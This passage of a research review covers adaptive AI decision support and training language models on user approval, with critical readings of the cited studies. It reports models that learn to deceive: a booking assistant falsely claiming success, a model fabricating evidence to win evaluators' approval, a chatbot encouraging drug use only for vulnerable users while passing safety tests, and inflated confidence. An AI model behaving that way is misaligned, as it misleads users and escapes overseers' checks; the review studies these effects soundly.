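In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on exercise prescriptions. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. Someone with osteoporosis, for example, needs low-impact exercise such as swimming. A simulated AI could recommend a set and explain why, give only the explanation, show its advice only if the participant clicked a button, or show nothing. According to Harvard's engineering school, the work has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

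Before each question, the learning system received the topic (such as safety or the person's goal), the participant's score on three initial questions, their record on that topic so far, and whether the AI was likely to be right. Its inputs also included the participant's "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, based on four questionnaire items. Each input except the topic had two levels, which made 64 possible states.

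To train the system, Buçinca and colleagues first collected answers from 142 people, who each received help of randomly varied kinds on 24 questions. They then ran Q-learning on the stored answers, so the system never had to try out bad help on new users. The reward was

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the participant answered the current question correctly, and $d$ is 1 if they later answered a question on the same topic correctly without help. One policy maximized immediate accuracy ($\lambda = 0$) and another maximized learning ($\lambda = 1$).

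The first experiment, with 316 participants, compared these policies with an AI that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. The AI was right on 71% of the questions. The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

| Need for cognition and type of question | Accuracy policy | Learning policy | Always recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, with help | 75% | 66% | 67% |
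| Low, with help | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| High, later and without help | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| Low, later and without help | 56% | 66% | 64% |

People in both groups did better with the accuracy policy than with constant recommendations. With this policy, people high in need for cognition did slightly better than the AI alone, although they got only 59% right by themselves. The learning policy did not produce significantly more learning than constant recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis, because they had predicted that the learning policy would do at least as well.

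Among people low in need for cognition, the accuracy policy led to worse results on the later questions than the learning policy (p = .02). The second experiment, with 964 people, didn't reproduce that difference but did confirm the benefit for immediate accuracy. The accuracy policy also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that learning was harder to improve because researchers know of few kinds of AI help that promote it.

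These gains depend on the system having information about whether the AI is right, which no real system has. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Harvard SEAS describes this input as how confident the AI is, but the experiments did not use a confidence estimate. The accuracy policy mostly showed recommendations when the AI was right and withheld them when it was wrong. With only two options, a system with this information could have reached 100% by recommending the other set whenever the AI was wrong.

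The experiments show that people do better when a system withholds bad advice, but they don't show how much of that benefit would remain with a realistic confidence estimate. A real system would need confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and even language models trained to state accurate confidence distinguish the two only moderately well on unfamiliar questions.

### Contextual bandits and stored decisions

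The accuracy policy had a discount factor of zero, so it treated each question as a contextual bandit problem and did not account for how help on one question might affect answers to later ones.

Suppose a program advises a user whether to follow the tax assistant or keep their own answer. The two contexts are arithmetic and deadlines, and the numbers are invented.

| Type of question | Right if the user follows the AI | Right if the user keeps their answer |
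|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 70% |
| Deadline | 50% | 70% |

If half the questions are of each type, always following the AI and never following it both give 70% accuracy. Following it only on arithmetic gives 80%. The program doesn't know these percentages at the start, so it has to balance using the option that looks best against testing the other one.

A common method adds a bonus to each option's score, with larger bonuses for options that have less data. In a simple version that treats each context separately, the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries. If following the AI on deadlines has been right in about half of 25 tries, its score is about 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If keeping the user's answer has been right in 2 of 4 tries, its score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the program tries that next.

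*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses bandit algorithms to indicate whose opinion to trust. The algorithm receives the details of a case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the decision they reached together. It predicts the best answer and marks each opinion as trustworthy if it matches that answer.

According to the abstract, this increased rewards by 10 to 38%. Henrique and Santos replayed decisions from three earlier studies rather than testing live users. In those studies, people had predicted whether speed daters wanted to meet again, estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release, or diagnosed bowel lesions. The table gives total rewards for one set of decisions from each study.

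| Stored decisions | People with AI | AI alone | Best algorithm | Gain over people with AI | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating | 2,175 | 2,373 | 3,270 | 50% | 38% |
| Defendants | 635,340 | 663,560 | 744,700 | 17% | 12% |
| Bowel lesions | 5,979 | 6,303 | 7,858 | 31% | 25% |

The published range therefore seems to describe the gain over the AI alone, and the gain over people using the AI was larger. But the comparison is between the algorithm's predictions and people's decisions, so it doesn't show that people would have followed the indicator.

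The gain on the defendant data may have nothing to do with knowing whom to trust. The best algorithm there, a decision tree, earned exactly the same total in all 100 random orderings of the data. This would happen if it predicted a 0% risk for everyone and 68% of the defendants kept to their terms. The reward was 100 minus the distance between the predicted risk and the outcome, which was either 0 or 100. This isn't a proper scoring rule, so it favors extreme predictions over accurate probabilities. If 68% kept to their terms, predicting 0% every time would earn 68 points on average, while predicting 30%, close to the actual rate of 32%, would earn only 57.

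The other two gains may partly reflect repeated cases. The 8,619 diagnoses covered only 504 lesions, so each lesion came up about 17 times on average. An algorithm that had seen one doctor's diagnosis of a lesion and its outcome might have recognised the same lesion when another doctor diagnosed it. On the speed-dating data, the best algorithm was right 94 to 97% of the time, which seems too high for predicting strangers' romantic preferences from scratch. A better test would evaluate the algorithm only on cases it had never seen.

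Bandits have also been tested with live users. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to choose which form of support to give each decision-maker, such as an expert consensus or a language model's prediction. They report evidence that personalizing this support is useful in practice when users benefit from having it.

### Typing speed as the reward

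A bandit is enough if the current help has no effect on later decisions. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) studies when it is useful to plan further ahead. The system decides whether to show a suggested completion as someone types, as commercial coding assistants also do. The reward is the typing time saved by an accepted suggestion, minus the time it takes to read suggestions.

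Let $L$ be the number of letters in a suggestion, and measure time in units of one typed letter. The net time saved is $(1-\alpha)L - \beta$ if the user accepts the suggestion, $-\alpha L - \beta$ if the user ignores it, and zero if the system shows nothing. The parameter $\alpha$ is the time it takes to read each letter, and $\beta$ is the fixed time it takes to look at a suggestion.

Suppose the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". With $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.115$, a correct suggestion of the last two letters earns a reward of 1.185 and a wrong one earns −0.815. The average is positive, so a system that considers only the immediate reward makes a suggestion. A system that looks ahead waits, because the third letter will show which word the user wants, and the system can then suggest the last letter for a reward of 0.535. If it suggested immediately,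 it would earn only 0.45 on average, even if it corrected itself after a mistake.

Chitnis and colleagues prove that this advantage exists for certain values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but their study of real users didn't support those values. Nine people typed sentences on a keyboard with suggestions. Looking at a suggestion delayed them by about 10 milliseconds if it was right and 50 if it was wrong, regardless of its length. These delays are close to zero compared with the time to type one letter, which is about 521 milliseconds in the model. With the measured delays, suggesting immediately is better than waiting in the "th" example, earning about 1.43 on average instead of 0.98.

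In simulations with an ideal typist, Chitnis and colleagues also found no evidence that reinforcement learning improved typing speed over a fixed confidence threshold. They did not find that real users accepted fewer suggestions after already seeing many. Planning for how a suggestion affects future behavior would be more valuable if people learned from bad suggestions to ignore later ones, and nine users are too few to rule out that they do.

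Typing speed may also have been the wrong reward. In a 2016 study, Quinn and Zhai found that people often preferred to have suggestions even when these slowed them down, because typing felt like less work. Chitnis and colleagues, who cite this study, recommend that future research look at convenience and satisfaction as well as speed. Both are harder to measure than speed, and rewarding satisfaction raises the earlier problem that users may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

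### Responding to low and high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adjusted the AI's help to how much users trusted it. After each of 30 problems, participants found out whether the AI was right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10, so the study didn't have to infer trust from behavior. Some participants answered two-option science questions, while doctors chose between four diagnoses. Everyone gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

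Trust affected how people used the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was lower.

If a user's last rating was below 5, the adaptive system added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, the system gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote both kinds of explanation in advance. Srinivasan and Thomason first tested each kind separately, comparing it with giving no explanations and with giving explanations whenever the user and the AI disagreed. The table shows the changes they report relative to no explanations. It covers science questions with a calibrated AI and with an overconfident AI, and diagnoses with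 a calibrated AI.

| User's trust | Added help | Targeted error | All inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting explanation | Rejecting right advice: down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons for doubt | Accepting wrong advice: down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

Combining the two kinds of help also gave complementary benefits. Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and even lowered doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people lost trust in the explanations after seeing too many misleading ones.

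These figures probably overstate how certain the benefit is. They cover only disagreements that occurred while trust was low or high, and the help could itself change who later reported low or high trust, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that the people being compared were alike. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and someone who always distrusted the AI contributed many more low-trust disagreements than others. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this uneven weighting and found that averaging by person instead gave very variable results.

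Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra time. A separate experiment with science questions tested delays without explanations. Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high, but showing a 10-second "thinking" message before the advice had little effect when trust was low.

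To use this method in a product, developers would need to estimate how much each user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict users' trust ratings from their earlier interactions, but the predictions were only moderately accurate and especially poor when trust was high or low, which is when the system needs them. Asking users for a rating after every answer would make prediction unnecessary, but some of the essay writers in Park and colleagues' experiment found repeated ratings distracting.

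### Changing the displayed confidence for each user

The adaptive system in *Adjust for Trust* left the AI's confidence percentage unchanged. A system could instead show a higher percentage to people who underuse its advice and a lower one to people who overuse it. Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments exaggerated the AI's confidence, but to suit how people typically respond rather than each individual. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's card experiment came closer to tailoring the percentage to each person, by correcting the AI's confidence to account for users' own confidence.

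Those corrections make the percentage more accurate for the particular case, whereas changing it to offset a user's general distrust would make it less accurate. Two colleagues could then see different percentages for the same answer, even if they had the same information about it. If one forwarded the answer to the other, neither could tell which percentage described the AI's accuracy. Adding an explanation or a pause avoids this problem because it doesn't change the percentage.

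### When adaptation becomes steering

A system that adapts to users' trust can still steer them toward its own answer, because a supporting explanation gives reasons for that answer whether or not it is right. In the overconfident version of the science task, the AI was right 64% of the time and people were right 67% of the time on their own, so some distrust was reasonable. A trust rating below 5 doesn't show that the user is wrong to doubt the AI. Conversely, Srinivasan and Thomason recognise that high trust may be appropriate when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and they suggest comparing trust with how trustworthy the AI is.

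A company that wanted users to accept its system's advice more often could keep the explanations that win over doubtful users and drop the ones that make trusting users more careful. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using trust estimates to manipulate people, and recommend telling users when a system models their trust.

One reply to this objection is to reward the system for the user's accuracy, as Buçinca and colleagues did. Suppose that when a user and an AI disagree on a question with two options, the AI is right 40% of the time. Suppose also that an explanation raises the chance that the user accepts the AI's answer from 30% to 70%, whether or not that answer is right. A system rewarded for acceptance would show the explanation. But the explanation lowers the user's accuracy from 54% to 46%, so a system rewarded for accuracy would leave it out.

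This reply works only if the developer can find out which answers were right, at least for a representative sample of decisions. It also leaves open whether the system should help users make good decisions now or learn to make them alone. A system that hides an AI's mistakes can improve users' decisions while making them think too highly of the AI. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, people high in need for cognition trusted the AI more under the accuracy policy than when it always made recommendations (3.8 versus 3.2 on a five-point scale). If they later used the same AI with its mistakes no longer hidden, they might trust its wrong answers too much.

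## Training experiments that reward user approval

When developers have no answer key, they often train language models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

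People's preferences, like their ratings, reflect more than accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that training on such preferences sometimes made responses less truthful.

In the simple model above, a system rewarded for acceptance does best by always stating 100% confidence. Three studies from 2024 tested the effects of rewarding real language models for approval. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Later work has weakened one of the results.

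### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate responses higher when they state high confidence. They took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even if the response was bad. When the better response had the low score, the reward models rated the worse one higher much more often than without the scores.

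Even a modest preference of this kind can have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies optimization pressure partly by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. If 20% of a model's answers overstate its confidence and the reward model always scores those above the rest, the user sees an overconfident answer 20% of the time with one draw, 59% with four draws, and 97% with 16, although the underlying model hasn't changed.

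Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with several rewards and tested it on six sets of questions on subjects including maths, science and general knowledge. The table shows averages over the six sets when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. AUROC is again the chance that the model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
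|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51% | 43 points | 55% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 54% | 41 points | 55% |
| Ordinary reward, with requests for confidence | 54% | 46 points | 51% |
| Retrained reward model | 54% | 37 points | 56% |
| Adjusted reward | 54% | 33 points | 54% |

According to the paper, ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but in these results the calibration error fell on four of the six sets. The third row is better evidence because some of the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the ordinary reward model could influence what it stated. This model's calibration error was 46 points, the same as if it had always claimed 10 out of 10. On two of the sets, its results exactly match those of a model that always does so. This is very close to what the simple acceptance model predicts. The same change hardly affected the average error of Mistral 7B, the other model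 in the study, so the effect isn't equally strong in every model.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections that don't need an answer key. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people liked and low confidence on responses that they rejected. The other removes the confidence score $s$, gets the reward $\hat{r}$ for the response alone, and compares it with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent rewards:

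$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1.0, a response that the reward model scores at 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 when stated at 90% confidence and 1.1 when stated at 10%. A response scored at 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for responses that score above the running average.

Both corrections reduced the calibration error without much change in accuracy, but an average error of 33 points is still very large. The AUROC also stayed close to 50%, so the corrected models mostly became less confident rather than better at recognising their mistakes. Two weaknesses in the formula could explain this. It treats popular responses as correct, and it is not a proper scoring rule, because it is linear in $s$ and the reward is therefore always highest at 0% or 100%.

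In 2025, Damani and colleagues and Bani-Harouni and colleagues did use answer keys and proper scoring rules, and reduced calibration error to 2 or 3 points on familiar questions. The models and datasets differ, but the gap suggests that correctness labels improve calibration far more than adjusting a preference score does.

### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

A reward model is only a substitute for human judges, so a response that exploits it might not fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after training.

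In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for anyone to read in full in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

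Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbots, and the other used a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
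|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs in every case, but correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

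The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

These results matter for the earlier idea of correcting users' verdicts for their known approval rates, because training can change those rates. Suppose training raises users' approval of wrong answers from 47% to 70%, while they still approve 95% of right ones. For the assistant that is right 60% of the time, a correction based on the old rates would then estimate its accuracy at 79%. The developer would have to check a new sample of answers after every round of training.

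### Doubts about the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and repeated part of the reading experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the shortened text. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. In their rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

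If a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, restored the passages for both the model and the reward model, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%.

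When the new setup was run with the short passages, the model learned almost nothing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the misleading behavior may also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and recruited no evaluators. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the problems intact. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation and that they had designed the reward models intentionally.

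The measurements of human judgment are still valid for the models that people saw. They show what effects rewarding approval can have when neither the model nor the source of its reward can identify the right answer, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. Users who ask about unfamiliar subjects often can't recognise the right answer either, but the model they ask usually has a better chance of getting it right. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the model misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

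Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and they say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. (OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 belongs to the next section.)

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Paid evaluators are usually anonymous to the model, while users may reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would exploit what users reveal. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

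In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant falsely reported that the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior such as drug use, and the assistant learned to provide it.

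Williams and colleagues then changed that second setting so that most users rewarded good advice and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. The descriptions originally presented them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared without such an obvious clue.

Harm concentrated in so few users is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. Standard tests may include no such users. When a model was trained with 2% vulnerable users, it scored no differently than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

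Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in several settings. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely reporting success but led it to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

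Experiments with simulated users can show that training will exploit a weakness in the feedback, but not how many real users have that weakness, because the researchers decide which answers the simulated users reward. Williams and colleagues argue that training would exploit the weakness even if only a small minority of real users had it, and concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two turns, whereas a real traveller would discover at the airport that there was no ticket, and might then stop using the assistant or complain publicly.

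Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as support from real people. That support is weaker now, and Micah Carroll, a lead author of the study with simulated users, is among those who questioned it.

### Ratings after the outcome

The booking assistant's false report earns a good rating because the user rates it before reaching the airport. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after people have learned what happened. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and might harm people, so the researchers use a language model to simulate the outcome before collecting the rating.

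In the main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Any other customer scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

When customers rated the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the score for their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers rated the chatbot after learning whether the product met their needs, both measures rose together, and the chatbot in the example said that no television had 8K. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast for restaurant recommendations and course advice. They also report that their method improved both satisfaction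 and real benefit in a study with human participants.

The same idea should make ratings more useful for calibration. Training on users' verdicts led the 60% assistant to state 77%. If learning the outcome lowers users' approval of wrong answers from 50% to 10%, the figure becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.61$$

which is almost exactly its true accuracy.

However, the simulation needs information about the truth, which came from a table of product features in the shopping task. If the simulator and the assistant both had the same wrong tax deadline, the simulation would show the user filing on time, and the assistant would be rewarded for its error. Liang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The method can therefore remove an incentive to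 mislead even when the simulator is imperfect, but it can't correct a mistake that the assistant and the simulator share.

### Learning from real conversations

Researchers have also trained models on feedback from real users, though mainly to improve the answers rather than the stated confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's response. Hearts are rare, but a large product receives enough of them to train on. They are also easy to interpret and correlate with whether users stay with the product, though none of these reasons for using hearts concerns whether the response is correct.

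What users write may contain more information than an emoji. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) detects feedback within conversations and finds that most negative feedback follows an unsatisfying answer. Training on this feedback improved results on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, but not on a harder test. Having a stronger model use the feedback to improve the weaker model's answers wasn't necessarily better than having it answer from scratch, so some of the apparent value of feedback may come from the stronger model.

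*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with improvements on both reasoning and other tasks after training models on users' written feedback and longer conversation histories. The two papers' results don't necessarily conflict, because the methods and tests differ. Feedback could help a model reason better if it explains what was wrong, but not if it complains about length or tone.

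That study used fixed training data. It predicts large gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but it didn't test one. An experiment with fixed data can't show the loop described earlier, in which a more confident assistant wins more approval and then learns from that approval.

To train a model's stated confidence, developers could use these conversations to find answers worth checking. If a user complains about a deadline, for example, developers have good reason to look it up, and what they find is a much better training label than the complaint.

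### Repeated claims that look like new evidence

An AI's confidence can also reinforce itself within a single conversation, without further training. Suppose the tax assistant names a deadline, the user passes it on to two colleagues, and both later mention it in messages that the user pastes into the chat. The chat then contains three reports of the same deadline, although nobody has checked it.

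*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a human-AI feedback loop with questions like whether a valve was open. The model started with one person's measurement. In each of three rounds, the simulation added a report of the model's own conclusion and one to three reports from simulated people repeating it. Each report named its source, so an ideal reasoner would have known that the repetitions added no new evidence.

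The number of repetitions depended on trust. If the model gives a probability $p$ that the valve is open, the simulation measures its confidence as $c = |2p - 1|$, which is 0 at 50% and 1 at complete certainty. Trust $\tau$ and the number of repetitions $m$ then follow

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,\tau + 0.4\,c \qquad\qquad m = 1 + \min\{2,\ \lfloor 3\,\tau_{\text{new}}\,c \rfloor\}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the model gives 80% in the first round and, after reading the repetitions, 90% in the second. Its confidence is then 0.6 and 0.8. The table works through both starting levels of trust that Huang and colleagues used.

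| Starting trust | Trust, round 1 | Repetitions, round 1 | Trust, round 2 | Repetitions, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.216 + 0.32 = 0.536 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72 | 2 | 0.432 + 0.32 = 0.752 | 2 |

The low-trust user's trust more than doubles in two rounds without anyone looking at the valve. The rule is prediction-error learning with a learning rate of 0.4, except that the target is the model's confidence instead of the outcome.

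Huang and colleagues compared two ways of training the models. Ordinary training taught them the correct probability for individual sets of reports. The new method also penalized them for changing their answer when a report only repeated old evidence, and for reacting wrongly to new evidence. After three rounds of repetition, Qwen3-4B's log-odds had moved by an average of 1.33 with ordinary training, enough to raise a probability from 80% to 94%. With the new method they moved by 0.38, enough to raise it from 80% to 85%. For Phi-4-mini, the new method reduced the average shift from 1.10 to 0.10.

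These gains depend on reports naming their sources correctly, and messages pasted into a chat often don't do that. Huang and colleagues also chose the trust rule, and no people took part. Real users who checked the valve could learn from the outcome, so a confident mistake would lower their trust instead of raising it.

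## Deployed products that learn from users' responses

Companies with popular AI products can collect far more user responses than any experiment can, and some train their systems on them. The products described here learn when to show a suggestion or what kind of reply people like, but not what probability to state. As in the training experiments, users' responses may be weak evidence of whether an answer was right.

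### Copilot's filter for unwanted suggestions

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows suggested code in grey when a programmer pauses. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type. Reading useless suggestions takes time, so Copilot hides some of them.

According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that an early version of this filter in Copilot used a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score predicted acceptance, but they don't know what GitHub trained it on.

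Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, built a more elaborate filter from the records of 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had accepted about a fifth of 168,807 suggestions. In a test on past records, the filter could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers had rejected. They estimate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but warn that this estimate is probably too high.

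The rise is smaller when calculated from the paper's own numbers. Programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that programmers had accepted, leaving 179 accepted suggestions out of 471, or 38%. The acceptance rate would still rise by more than two thirds, but programmers would lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. A company that looked only at the acceptance rate would miss this loss. GitHub later put a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

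The same research also shows how much acceptance depends on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers looked back at their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62% to 84%. A rejection may therefore mean only that the programmer was busy. Mozannar and colleagues add that even a rejected suggestion can be useful. It might, for example, remind the programmer of a function's name.

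### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. The model runs whenever the user types or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor used reinforcement learning to train the Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions, instead of filtering them out separately.

In the simple version that Jackson and colleagues describe, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

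$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above that threshold. Cursor could set any other threshold $t$ by giving $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection. The reward has the same form as the earlier one, which gave 1 for an accepted right answer and −1 for an accepted wrong one and so set the threshold at 50%. But Cursor's reward depends on whether the user accepts the code, not on whether the code is right. The reward Cursor uses in practice is more complicated and also accounts for the length of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

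Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and training makes those that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. Suppose the model shows a suggestion in 50 of 100 similar situations, and users accept 20 of the 50. The rewards for showing suggestions add up to 20 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, compared with 0 when it showed nothing. Training therefore makes the model more likely to show a suggestion in such situations. If users had accepted only 5, the total would be −7.5, and training would make suggestions less likely.

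This calculation needs data from the current version of the model. After an update changes what the model suggests, the old records cover suggestions that the new version might rarely make and include no reactions to its new ones. Cursor therefore has to release the updated model and collect users' responses before it can calculate the next update. At the time of the post, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow at most 12 to 16 updates a day. Buçinca and colleagues could train their adaptive system entirely on stored answers because it chose among four kinds of help, all of which participants had already tried. A model that writes code can make far too many different suggestions for stored answers to cover them all.

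Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Cursor doesn't give the original acceptance rate, but if it was 30%, users accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions in place of those 1,000, and users would accept about 303 and reject 487. Almost all of the improvement would then come from interrupting users less, without the loss of accepted suggestions that Copilot's more aggressive research filter would have caused. Jackson and colleagues don't describe how they compared the two models, so part of the difference could come from other changes in the model or in what users were working on.

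### Acceptance and correct code

Cursor's model has learned to be selective, which is different from being calibrated. The reward only requires it to show suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withhold the rest. A suggestion with a 30% chance looks the same on screen as one with a 95% chance, and the user sees no confidence estimate to check.

The model also has no reason to separate working code from code that people accept. The chances in this table are invented.

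| Suggestion | Chance the code is right | Chance of acceptance | Average reward if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine line | 95% | 90% | 0.65 |
| Plausible code with a hidden bug | 5% | 80% | 0.55 |
| A correct fix that looks unfamiliar | 95% | 20% | −0.05 |

A model trained on this reward would show the hidden bug and withhold the correct fix. This matters less when Tab finishes a line that the programmer already has in mind. The programmer then decides whether the suggestion is correct, much as the people in *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* decided where the threshold was, so acceptance is close to a true label. Acceptance is a poor label when the suggestion contains something the programmer didn't know and doesn't test.

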